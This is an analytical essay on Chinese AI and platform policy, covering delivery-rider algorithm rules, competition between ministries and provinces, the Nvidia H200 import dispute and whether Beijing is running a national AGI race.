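The strongest evidence is what advisers on the draft told Sheehan. They knew the process firsthand, and the provisions on workers fit the rest of the rules so poorly that their inclusion needs some outside explanation. An engineering manager at one of the two platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. That suggests the pressure reached the people who wrote the software, though one unnamed manager's account cannot establish how much the algorithm changed.

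The content of the July guidance also fits this account, since it covers deadlines, low pay, bad weather, insurance and access to buildings, all of which *Renwu* had described. The CAC seems to have picked up the article's language even earlier. In November 2020 it published a post urging companies not to turn consumers into "prisoners to algorithms", and Chuang took this as an echo of *Renwu*'s image of riders trapped in a system. But the post was about consumers, and by then many people were using similar language.

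The government was already turning against the platforms, which is the main difficulty in crediting delivery workers with the new rules. On the day of the CAC's post, regulators released draft antitrust guidelines aimed at large technology companies, and they later fined Meituan about $530 million. Sheehan and Du think officials probably did not commission the article, but that censors might have found it too inflammatory a few years earlier, when the government was championing these companies. The outcry therefore depended partly on the state's decision to allow it.

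The government also had economic reasons to protect platform workers. In July 2021 Premier Li Keqiang said that more than 200 million people were in flexible employment, many of them migrants from the countryside. Officials had been relying on such jobs to employ people who could not find other work as unemployment rose after the first wave of Covid-19. A magazine article about meal deliveries cannot explain the breadth of the State Council's July measures, which covered drivers as well as food couriers and included insurance for injuries at work and access to pensions for migrants.

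Without the article, the government would probably still have punished Meituan for monopolistic conduct and extended social insurance to platform workers. It would have had less reason to tell companies how strict a delivery algorithm could be, or to put a labour clause in the internet regulator's rules on recommendation algorithms. The government already wanted to regulate these companies, but the article probably changed what it regulated.

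### Strikes and arrests

Riders had been protesting for years before *Renwu* wrote about them. China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation that tracked labour disputes, recorded ten strikes by food delivery riders in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019. The increase did not produce national rules on delivery algorithms, but it may have made officials more receptive to the article. A leadership that worries about unrest would have noticed the strikes, even if the advisers who spoke to Sheehan named a different cause.

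The authorities punished riders who tried to organise around these complaints. Chen Guojiang led an alliance of several thousand riders. In February 2021 he posted a video accusing Ele.me of failing to pay promised holiday bonuses, according to The China Project's *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system*. Weeks earlier, an Ele.me rider had set himself on fire over 5,000 yuan (about $770) in unpaid wages. About half a million people watched Chen's video, and Ele.me apologised. A week later, on 25 February, police raided the flat he shared with other riders. Prosecutors later charged him with "picking quarrels", a vague offence that Chinese authorities often use against activists.

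Chen, a leading organiser, was arrested after the *Renwu* article and was in detention in the months before the July guidance granted some of what riders wanted. Detaining an organiser and then making concessions need not reflect a divided government. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, co-signed both the July guidance and the recommendation rules. Under the guidance, the official trade unions are also to recruit riders and take part in talks about their pay and deadlines, which would give riders a Party-controlled channel for their complaints. King and colleagues found that online censors drew a similar line between complaining and organising.

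Delivery workers therefore influenced the rules mostly through other people. They described their work to Sun and to *Renwu*'s reporters, who turned these accounts into an argument officials were willing to hear. The riders themselves had no way to hold the government to its promises, which affects whether the rules made any difference.

### Did the work get safer?

A good test would compare time limits and accident rates for similar trips before and after 2021. The platforms track every delivery and could make this comparison, but outside researchers have to rely mainly on surveys and interviews.

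Sun surveyed nearly 10,000 delivery workers from 2017 onwards. According to Sixth Tone, the share of full-time riders who said they worked more than ten hours a day rose from 36.5 percent in 2018 to 62.6 percent in 2021. She attributed this partly to a surge of people turning to gig work, which a rule on algorithms would not prevent. Her figures end before Article 20 took effect, so they don't show whether the rule worked. A smaller project in Beijing, cited by Pekingnology, found that over 84 percent of riders there worked more than ten hours a day in the summer of 2018, far above Sun's figure for that year, so the results depend a good deal on which riders answer.

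Interviews offer little sign of quick improvement. Seow and Zhang (2021), reporting for the news agency AFP four months after the July guidance, met riders who still felt the deadlines put their lives at risk. One said his time limit included the cooking time, so he took the blame when a restaurant was slow. China Labour Bulletin's *中国外卖行业研究报告* (2023) argued that policy had not kept pace with the platforms' violations. It described the regulation since 2021 as late, the companies' response as passive and the official unions' work as a formality.

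Sun was still describing similar problems in an April 2026 lecture, which Chen (2026) summarised in *Food Delivery Workers and Their Algorithmic Labor in the Platform Economy*. Riders often carried ten or more orders in half an hour at busy times, and traffic violations and accidents were frequent. The software still planned routes that ignored rivers and overpasses, and estimated times from straight-line distances. Sun was drawing on ten years of fieldwork, so some of her examples may be old, but she did not present these faults as solved.

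The most detailed official evidence comes from Shanghai. The Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026) is a reply to a local legislator who wanted a minimum time for deliveries. Together with the regulator's 2025 reply, it lets readers compare the July 2021 guidance with what platforms in Shanghai now do.

| Problem | July 2021 guidance | Shanghai in 2025–26 |
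|---|---|---|
| Short deadlines | Relax them "appropriately" | At least 30 minutes for trips of up to 3 km, and 45 minutes for 3–5 km |
| Software that learns from dangerous riding | Do not use the "strictest algorithm" | Platforms exclude very fast trips and trips with traffic violations from the data |
| Long shifts | After 4 hours, a warning and 20 minutes without new orders | Taobao Flash Sale: warning after 4 hours, 20-minute stop after 11. Meituan: first warning after 8 hours, compulsory rest after 12 |
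| Slow restaurants and restricted buildings | More pick-up lockers and better cooperation with building managers | Extra time for the rider |

The change to the data is probably the most important improvement because it addresses the loop that shortened deadlines. It followed the campaign against harmful algorithms that four central agencies began in late 2024, more than three years after the guidance. Platforms also began showing a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute.

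The minimum times are less generous than they look. One rider in *Renwu*'s article was upset in 2019 because his limit for two kilometres had fallen from 32 minutes to 30. Shanghai now allows a 30-minute limit for trips of up to three kilometres. The minimum helps with very short trips, such as the one-kilometre order that another rider had to deliver in 20 minutes. The Shanghai minimum comes from a code that a local e-commerce association wrote in 2023 with guidance from the city's commerce officials and traffic police. The regulator said in May 2026 that no national or local law set a specific delivery time, and that it preferred industry pledges because legislation would take too long.

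The gap between what Beijing requested and what platforms did is widest on rest breaks. In 2021 seven central agencies asked platforms to stop sending workers orders for 20 minutes after four hours of continuous work. Five years later, Taobao Flash Sale, Alibaba's successor to Ele.me, was enforcing that break in Shanghai only after 11 hours. This is better evidence that the centre often leaves its requests vague and unenforced than that it is unable to enforce them, because the guidance was not legally binding and the leadership may never have cared enough about rest breaks to insist on them. A foreign government might still reasonably ask how well Beijing could enforce a promise about much more valuable algorithms.

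Party officials have ways to press companies harder. The Shanghai regulator says that since April 2025 the social work department of the city's Party committee and six other agencies have pushed for changes to Taobao Flash Sale's algorithms. They worked through the company's internal Party committee and focused on riders' safety, rest, pay, access to information and say in decisions.

### New rules and a new price war

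In December 2025 SAMR published a national standard for delivery platforms. Under it, platforms should assume that a scooter averages no more than 15 kilometres an hour, which gives a rider at least 12 minutes on the road for a three-kilometre trip. This is more precise than anything in the 2021 guidance, but the standard doesn't set a total delivery time, so a platform could still allow too little time at the restaurant and in the lift. The standard is only a recommendation, but Meituan, JD and Taobao promised to adopt it, according to *New rules for food delivery sector* (Cheng 2025).

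Protecting riders was only one purpose of the standard, which also covers excessive platform fees, aggressive sales tactics and "ghost kitchens". Fan (2025) reported in *Food delivery platforms set for healthier growth* that experts expected the draft to curb "involution-style" competition, a Chinese term for rivalry in which companies spend more and more without any of them gaining an advantage. The online retailer JD had recently entered the market, and the platforms were spending heavily on subsidies. A government that wanted to end a price war would have had reason to issue much of this standard even if nobody had complained about riders' conditions.

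Competition was also improving some conditions, because the platforms needed to attract riders as well as customers. In August 2025 Meituan said that it would abolish fines for late deliveries by the end of the year. Dao Insights linked the decision to pressure from JD and Alibaba, which were improving their own treatment of riders. If Meituan kept its promise, riders lost one of their main reasons to speed, and competition may have contributed to that as much as Article 20 did. Meanwhile, the Shanghai legislator complained that some platforms had made extreme delivery speed a selling point.

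Central authorities issued more guidance on platform workers in April 2026, and further measures were agreed in Beijing in August. The government evidently still considered the problem unsolved five years after the first guidance.

### From delivery apps to AI and jobs

In October 2026 the General Office of the State Council took up the much larger question of how to protect employment as AI spreads. According to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), the guidelines contain 18 tasks. Officials are to assess the risk of AI displacing workers, set up early warnings and help people move to new jobs. They are also to improve social security for people in flexible employment and protect those who work alongside machines.

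A clause missing from Xinhua's summary of the guidelines calls for care over the pace of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries. It goes further than the delivery rules in one respect, because it allows for the possibility that China might sometimes want to use AI more slowly. But it applies to factories and services that adopt AI, and doesn't limit companies that develop more powerful models. The guidelines also promote using AI to create jobs and new businesses.

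Four months earlier, *Workers' Daily*, the newspaper of the official trade union federation, had called for a "dam" to protect workers' rights. It urged regulators to supervise AI algorithms more closely and said that automation meant only to cut jobs should not be left to the market alone. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections*, discussed the article alongside a Citigroup estimate that AI could displace 70 million Chinese workers.

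This looks rather like the sequence that began with *Renwu*, but the evidence is much weaker. No adviser has publicly linked the guidelines to the *Workers' Daily* article or to a public outcry. Xinhua presents them as part of a five-year plan to put employment first and mentions no complaints from workers. The publisher of *Workers' Daily* is part of the party-state and was one of the seven bodies behind the 2021 delivery guidance. Sheehan points out that official media sometimes prepare the ground for future policies, so the article may reflect a debate already under way in the government.

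Public pressure could still have mattered in a way that is hard to detect. Chinese leaders have long treated mass unemployment as a threat to stability. If they issued the guidelines because they expected anger over lost jobs, the public influenced the policy without having to protest or complain.

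## Whether Beijing can align ministries, local governments and companies

Delivery platforms that fell short on rest breaks had ignored a suggestion from Beijing rather than an order. Other conflicts over AI inside China call for the same distinction. The leaders may not have chosen between two goals, leaving ministries, provinces and companies to pursue whichever suits them, or they may have chosen and been ignored. Only the second case shows that the centre lacks control, but both are a problem for race models, which require a Chinese decision as an input.

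### How ministries trade clauses for signatures

Ministries do much of their bargaining while drafting rules. The CAC alone issued the August 2021 draft rules on recommendation algorithms. Three other agencies, including SAMR, signed the final version, which had a new provision barring companies from using algorithms for monopolistic or unfair business practices. Sheehan infers that SAMR most likely asked for the provision, and sees it as an example of how the CAC bargains for other agencies' support.

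SAMR had an obvious motive, since it took a series of antitrust actions against the big platforms between 2020 and 2022. But neither agency has described the exchange. The CAC could have added the provision on its own initiative, at a time when Xi was calling for "common prosperity" and several regulators were putting pressure on these companies.

If Sheehan is right, both agencies got what they wanted. The CAC gave up little, because it was restricting the companies covered by the provision anyway. Bargains like this make a rule longer and less coherent, but they don't create conflicts between ministries' policies, and a foreign analyst could usually ignore them.

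### Control or growth

Beijing finds it harder to reconcile the Cyberspace Administration of China's wish to control what people see online with the economic agencies' wish for growth. In a history of Chinese AI policy since 2017, the Carnegie Endowment says the balance between the two shifts with the economy and with Chinese leaders' view of how their technology compares with America's.

| Period | Leading agency | Emphasis | Conditions |
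|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Ministry of Science and Technology | Growth | Economy growing at about 6.5% a year; China trying to catch up |
| 2020 to late 2022 | CAC | Control | 8.4% growth in 2021; confidence in Chinese facial recognition and other AI |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | CAC and NDRC | Growth | 3.1% growth in 2022; ChatGPT; American controls on chip exports |
| Since early 2025 | Unsettled | Mixed | DeepSeek's success; a weak economy |

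The agencies that favoured growth made their clearest gain in 2023, when the CAC had to soften its draft rules on generative AI. Baidu, which was about to compete with ChatGPT, quietly lobbied for changes, and scholars published their own proposals. One of them, Zhang Linghan, titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". The NDRC signed the final version second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese officials measure influence partly by the order of signatures, which affects budgets and careers. The NDRC also began pressing for checks on the economic effects of new regulations, and the government put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law.

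Companies still had to file their chatbots with the CAC, however, and its staff audited how the chatbots answered politically sensitive questions. Each side thus got what mattered most to it. One would expect roughly this result either from bargaining between ministries or from a leader who wanted some of what each side wanted.

A single leader could have produced the whole swing without changing preferences. Suppose the leader will accept strict rules that reduce growth by one percentage point, as long as growth stays at or above 5 percent. That leader would impose the rules when the economy is growing at 8.4 percent and drop them when it is growing at 3.1 percent. By 2023 a leader had strong reasons to worry about growth. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent that June, and a few months earlier people had protested in the streets against Covid lockdowns.

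The policy swing is harder to fit into race models, which fix China's payoffs in advance, because American actions helped cause it. ChatGPT's release and the chip controls of October 2022 both made Chinese leaders more willing to relax their control over AI companies. Nobody can say how large this effect was, because the property slump and the end of the lockdowns pushed policy in the same direction.

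Since DeepSeek's success in early 2025, the two conditions have favoured opposite policies. Leaders are more confident about Chinese AI, which in the past led to tighter control, but they still need growth. They have pursued control through labelling rules and a large enforcement campaign, and growth through the AI Plus programme. The leadership appears to have postponed choosing between the two, which would explain the mixed policy without any ministry having defied it.

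### Paying companies to register their models

Local governments have their own money, so they can act on their preferences more easily than ministries can. The best recent evidence comes from the algorithm registry, where, since 2023, companies have had to file generative AI models before releasing them to the public. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records filed up to November 2025.

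Private companies dominated the filings throughout, and most of the state bodies that filed models had built them for a narrow purpose. China Mobile had filed three models and China Telecom five. Tongji University had built CivilGPT for civil engineers, and the information centre of Guangxi, a region on the Vietnamese border, had built a model for Chinese and South-East Asian law. Public hospitals had registered five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks had registered seven customer-service assistants.

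Five provincial-level regions (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) accounted for over 80 percent of the models that companies built or put to use, and the top three for over 60 percent. The five produce about 35 percent of China's economic output, so output alone cannot explain their share. They also have much of the country's technical talent, and their cities and districts pay companies to file.

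Dozens of cities in these five places offer between 500,000 and 5 million yuan (about $71,500 to $715,000) for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025. The start-up MiniMax reported spending about $535,000 on rented computing to train its M1 model, less than Xuhui's top reward. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offers 50 million yuan for a foundation model trained on at least 10 billion tokens (fragments of text), far fewer than the trillions used to train leading models. Many cities also give out vouchers for computing power.

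The payments cities offer for registering models distort the count of registered models. Companies have a reason to register models they otherwise wouldn't, and to choose the city that pays most. Local officials then cite the total as a sign of innovation. The records also include companies that only put someone else's model into an app, so a hospital's chatbot and DeepSeek each count as one entry.

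Other features of the registry lower the count. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models share a single entry, because companies rarely refile when they release a new version. Military systems, tools that companies use internally and services abroad don't appear. Approval usually takes two to five months, so the registry's dates lag. The totals also depend on what is counted. The Carnegie Endowment gives 238 generative AI services filed with the CAC in 2024, far fewer than Qian's records for the whole period would suggest, partly because Qian also counts separate functions for generating images, sound or video.

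Qian concludes that China's AI industry is less centralised and more commercial than the idea of a national race implies. The records support this when it comes to who builds and who subsidises public products. They are weaker evidence about state control, because private owners can still follow state instructions and the cities are competing for approvals that only a central regulator's system can grant. The registry also leaves out the military and internal projects that a foreign government would worry about most.

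### A warning that keeps coming back

Beijing has repeatedly told local governments not to duplicate one another's AI projects. In July 2025, Xi cautioned against excessive local investment in AI, according to The Star's *China warns against 'disorderly competition' in booming AI race* (2025). On 1 August, the NDRC promised uniform standards for what local governments may do to attract companies, according to Caixin's *China Acts to Stamp Out 'Involution' and Unfair Competition* (2025). When it discussed AI later that month, it still listed these standards among its tasks for the second half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap*.

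The centre was also urging the same governments to move faster. On 26 August the State Council (2025) published its opinions on AI Plus, addressed to every province and ministry. Three days later Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" among provinces, as Fortune (2025) reported. *AI set for greater policy support* (Tan and Ouyang, 2025) reports that Zhang also promised more investment in major AI projects at the same briefing. The South China Morning Post reported that the NDRC would keep issuing vouchers to help companies pay for computing power. A mayor could therefore have cited the briefing to justify building a data centre.

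Much of the waste occurred in data centres. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on China's March 2026 five-year plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says that local governments had raced to build data centres to meet targets, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or demand. Many state companies and agencies also ran their own small data centres instead of renting capacity. As a result, China was spreading scarce AI chips across sites that could not use them efficiently. Schaefer reads the plan's call for "orderly construction" as an attempt by the central government to regain control over where data centres are built.

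Central planners were still working on coordination that summer. In August the NDRC was studying a mechanism to bring together the two grid companies, the three telecoms operators and several computing firms, according to the financial news site JRJ. That month its spokesperson, Li Chao, also warned local governments against rushing blindly into robotics, as MLex's *China cautions local governments against indiscriminate robotics investment* (2026) reported. The warning again came with encouragement, including new support for collecting training data and testing robots in real workplaces, according to Global Times' *China requires robotics industry development to suit local conditions* (2026). Robotics revenue had risen 24.5 percent in the first half of the year, according to the business news service Yicai.

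A few days later, a commentary on the *Beijing Daily* website counted the NDRC's warnings since August 2025 and complained that some places were still building industrial parks before they had any industry to put in them. It compared robotics with electric cars, batteries and solar panels, where a similar rush had led to overcapacity that was expensive to correct. A newspaper run by the capital's Party committee is unlikely to have published this if all local governments had heeded the warnings.

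Still, the repeated warnings are only moderate evidence that local governments disobeyed. The 2026 warning was about robots, and local governments may have cut back on data centres in the meantime. More importantly, the NDRC's public warnings included no limit on the number of projects and no penalty for building too many. Local officials could reasonably conclude that Beijing disliked waste but would still reward them for a successful AI industry.

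### Is local competition a method?

Defenders of the single-actor assumption reply that Beijing wants the provinces to compete. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a commentary from the American think tank FAI, presents both as parts of one industrial policy. The history of state investment funds supports this view. Governments in China set up an average of 238 venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, according to research cited by the Carnegie Endowment. After 2017, the national AI plan redirected this existing system towards AI. The funds also reached inland areas that private investors avoided. More recently, Liaoning province responded to the AI Plus programme by setting a target of an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027, much as provinces had responded to the 2017 plan.

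Cheng and Lim argue that this flexibility is part of how the system works. Local governments choose which projects to support and enforce rules selectively, and companies help shape those rules. In the DigiChina forum, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang argues that once Beijing decides a sector is strategic, hierarchy lets it align legislation, permits and local trials faster than a democracy usually can. By March 2026, robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities, while American companies, some of which had started testing years earlier, had permission for commercial service in only six cities.

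Competition between provinces can be both sensible and wasteful. Suppose each province that tries to build a robotics industry spends 1 billion yuan and has a 30 percent chance of success, and the country gains 12 billion yuan if at least one succeeds. If four provinces try, the chance that at least one succeeds is 76 percent, and the country's expected gain after costs is 5.1 billion yuan. A fifth province would add less to the expected gain than the 1 billion yuan it spent.

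But the provinces calculate differently. If one successful province collects the whole 12 billion, joining is worthwhile until eleven provinces are competing. By then, the expected gain to the country has shrunk to less than 0.8 billion. A planner in Beijing would want to encourage the first four provinces and discourage the other seven, and might well issue the mix of subsidies and warnings that the NDRC has issued. Each province, however, has a reason to think the warnings are meant for others.

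The reply is therefore convincing about why Beijing starts these competitions, but less so about whether Beijing controls them. If both the competition and the waste count as part of the plan, no evidence could contradict the theory. A better test is whether Beijing can stop a competition that has gone further than it wants, and the evidence from AI projects is mixed so far. Zhang's robotaxi example doesn't test this, because the cities wanted robotaxis too.

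### What the campaign of 2020–2022 showed

Companies have less protection from Beijing than provinces do. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. In early November the authorities suspended the public share sale of his payments company, Ant Group, two days before what would have been the world's largest listing. In April 2021 China's market regulator, SAMR, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices, and that October it fined Meituan.

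The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York at the end of June 2021. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had suggested delaying the listing, and that Didi had gone ahead because it had no explicit order to stop. Within days the CAC opened a cybersecurity investigation and removed Didi's app from Chinese app stores. Didi left the New York exchange the following year, and the CAC fined it about $1.2 billion.

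The campaign is the strongest evidence that no Chinese company can defy the centre for long. The government was also willing to accept large economic losses. In the same period it destroyed most of the private tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars. If the Politburo told Alibaba to stop training a particular model, Alibaba would have strong reason to comply, given past experience.

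However, some of what the campaign achieved was easier than halting superintelligence would be. The authorities can see a share listing or an app in a store, and can block either with one decision. The harder requirements were less successful. The Carnegie Endowment judges that many provisions in the recommendation rules, such as the duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce. The pressure on companies also eased after 2022, when the economy needed them. Beijing had shown that it could punish any company it chose, but not that it would keep up the pressure as the damage to growth increased.

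### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

The best-documented recent conflict between companies and the state is over the H200, a powerful chip that the American company Nvidia makes for training and running AI models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent wanted large numbers of H200s. Beijing wanted them to buy Chinese chips, so that domestic manufacturers would grow and China would depend less on the United States.

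Beijing's import restrictions, rather than the usual US export controls, were the main obstacle to Chinese companies buying Nvidia's H200 chips. Washington began considering H200 exports case by case in January 2026 and later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

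In July Beijing partly gave way. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they applied and said how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be below 200,000, which *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) puts at less than half of what the companies had asked for. Analysts whom Feng consulted for *Game-changer?* (2026) thought that Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of computing power for training and still aimed for self-sufficiency in the long term.

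Far fewer chips arrived than even the lower figure suggested. By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest of their American allowance outside the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) also describes this condition. Regulators told the companies they could ship chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. In early November about 600,000 H200s were stored there while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no plans to resume.

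| Stage | Number of H200 chips |
|---|---|
| Maximum under American approvals | Up to 100,000 for each company, or 1 million for ten |
| Chinese companies' requests | More than 400,000 |
| Total that Beijing was considering in July | Possibly below 200,000 |
| Deliveries to the mainland by November | About 10,000 each for several companies |
| Stock in Hong Kong in November | About 600,000 |

The Hong Kong figure is somewhat uncertain because it comes from two unnamed people. Nvidia said it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter ending 25 October. At $25,000 to $30,000 per H200, that would buy only 80,000 to 96,000 of them. The rest of the stock may have come from earlier quarters or may not have been sold yet. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, didn't explain why shipments had stopped, so Beijing's restrictions are a likely but unconfirmed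 cause.

Even allowing for these doubts, the state got most of what it wanted. Some of China's richest companies badly needed the chips and had American permission to buy them, but received only about a tenth of the amount allowed. The July concession shows that officials listened to the companies. The result also suited Chinese chipmakers, so Beijing was siding with one group of companies against another, and its policy may partly reflect the chipmakers' lobbying.

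In the chip dispute, Beijing accepted slower progress in exchange for its own supply chain. A government that cared only about getting ahead quickly would presumably have let the chips in. But a single planner with a long horizon might also have kept them out, so a race model that treats China as one actor can represent the choice, provided that speed isn't China's only goal in the model.

The dispute also shows Beijing holding companies back from something that would have helped them build more powerful AI, which is part of what a moratorium would require. This was unusually easy to enforce because imported chips have to pass through customs. Customs checks don't cover Chinese chips already inside the country or chips that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad.

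### When the centre gives an order and nobody obeys

None of these conflicts over AI includes a clear case of the leadership giving a specific order that was not carried out. Even Didi had reportedly ignored only a suggestion. Local governments come closest, because some kept building after Xi personally told them to be careful, but he did not tell any province to cancel a particular project.

Outside AI, local officials have sometimes failed to carry out Xi's direct orders. In 2014 Xi ordered officials in Shaanxi province to deal with villas that developers had built illegally in the Qinling mountains, a protected area near Xi'an. Local officials reported that they had found 202 villas and dealt with them. Xi repeated the instruction several times over the next four years with little effect. In 2018 he sent a team from Beijing, which found well over a thousand villas, and the authorities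 demolished almost all of them. The Party later punished many of the officials responsible. According to a 2019 state television documentary, Xi had issued six instructions in all.

The villas case suggests that Beijing can overcome determined local resistance, but that doing so may take years, during which it may not know it is being deceived. Four years would be a long delay in AI. China could also break an agreement with a foreign government without its leaders intending to or even knowing.

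Beijing watches its leading AI companies much more closely than it watched those mountains. The Carnegie Endowment cites reports that officials in Zhejiang screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's managers, and that some of its employees have had to hand over their passports. Provincial officials were enforcing these controls for the centre, on a matter that Beijing had clearly marked as national security.

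## Whether China is running one national race to AGI

Beijing can hold back Alibaba's chip imports and restrict the movements of DeepSeek's staff, so it has some means of steering the companies that build China's most powerful AI. For there to be a national race to AGI, Chinese leaders would also have to want AGI itself, hurry because they feared that the United States would build it first, and push companies and local governments towards it. Specialists who have read the same policy documents disagree about whether this is happening.

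### Evidence of a directed effort

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) argues in detail that China is running one national race to AGI. Johnson traces the goal to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed theories of general AI among its research subjects. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to venture into uncharted areas of AI. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city adopted measures to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Shanghai announced its own AGI research programme in April 2025.

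That same month, Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. DeepSeek's R1 model had surprised the world three months earlier, and Johnson reads Xi's words as tacit approval of AGI as a realistic goal. In August, the State Council's AI Plus policy set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. In Johnson's account, the state provides computing centres, research money and technical standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to apply breakthroughs on a large scale.

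Xi's words are good evidence that he sees AI as a contest between countries, but weaker evidence about AGI, because he was speaking about AI in general. In the same speech he told officials to emphasise practical applications and warned of unprecedented risks. Johnson acknowledges that Xi's 2018 speech did not use the term AGI, and the passages Johnson quotes from the AI Plus policy do not use it either.

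A Politburo statement from April 2023, which Johnson does not cite, is more direct. It called on officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to guard against risks. The term is the standard Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", and Chinese officials have often used it for systems like ChatGPT, which had become famous a few months before the statement. The Politburo may have been endorsing AGI, or it may only have wanted China to develop good chatbots.

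The local programmes are similarly ambiguous. In December 2023 Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with large data centres, held a "general AI" competition that attracted more than 120 companies. Anhui province co-hosted another and offered some winners subsidies worth millions of dollars if they brought their projects there. Johnson describes local governments as testbeds for the national goal, but they also resemble the provinces in Zeng's account, which adopted Beijing's slogans to attract investment. The Anhui contest is weak evidence that anyone in Beijing is working to a timetable for AGI.

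### What the state asks of its labs and its army

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, thinks Washington has mistaken a fiercely competitive industry for a single actor directed by the state. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he points out that leading Chinese labs make money in different ways. MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from selling access to its models abroad, while Z.AI earns over 60 percent from installing models on business customers' own computers. Several labs release their models for anyone to download, which Graylin attributes to separate commercial motives rather than a national strategy for spreading Chinese AI. Alibaba, for example, wanted to sell more cloud computing, and DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers.

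According to Graylin, neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. If so, the Chinese state had not planned the breakthrough that Johnson treats as a turning point in the national effort. Chinese officials did know about the company by the day it released R1, when its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang.

Graylin accepts that the state can direct these companies when it thinks critical national interests are at stake. The state has pushed some leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. Like the restrictions on Nvidia's H200s, this promotes self-sufficiency rather than the fastest progress to AGI.

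Military AI is harder to judge because so much of it is secret. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, a model the American company Meta lets anyone download, into a tool for military intelligence. The armed forces clearly want AI, but one would not expect an army with its own AGI project to borrow a free foreign model. Such a project could exist without outsiders knowing, but it would need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, and Katzke and Futerman doubted that the United States could hide a project of that size.

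### Is the race mainly an American story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Johnson's. In The Wire China in 2025, they argued that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They reported that most of the country's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising but probably inadequate route to AGI. Top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of major investment in anything like the Manhattan Project. The leaders wanted an economy less dependent on cheap exports, which meant getting businesses to adopt AI.

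In their view, American companies were racing one another to AGI and using China as the justification. The companies cited Chinese competition when they asked the US government for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a chapter in which Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and describes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

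The companies' motives are a reason to check their claims about a Chinese race, but do not show whether those claims are true. A company that wanted less regulation would talk about a race whether or not there was one. The evidence about Chinese advisers and budgets therefore matters more than the evidence about American lobbying. It is also the most likely to be out of date, because AI has advanced a great deal since 2025 and advisers who doubted that AGI was close may have changed their minds.

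In October 2026, however, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China was not obviously talking or behaving in public as if it was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also noted that neither country had imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Their judgment is only partly independent support, since they rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work among other sources. They add that China might feel compelled to start racing if the idea of a race takes hold. An American planner who assumed that China was racing could therefore help cause it to race.

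### Several races at once

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argues by contrast that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars in pursuit of AGI while Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China Is Running Multiple AI Races* summarises his March 2026 commentary. DeepSeek's V3.2 model nearly matched leading American models on complex reasoning because it used a method of relating the parts of a long text to one another that needs less computation. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Chinese carmakers have added voice assistants and driver assistance to their vehicles, and Chinese robotics companies are trying to mass-produce humanoid robots.

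Chan's distinction works better for robots and cars than for efficiency. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, a lab can use half as much, or use the same amount to train a better model. A company short of advanced chips would pursue efficiency even if AGI were its only goal. So the efficiency race could be China's version of the AGI race, run with fewer chips.

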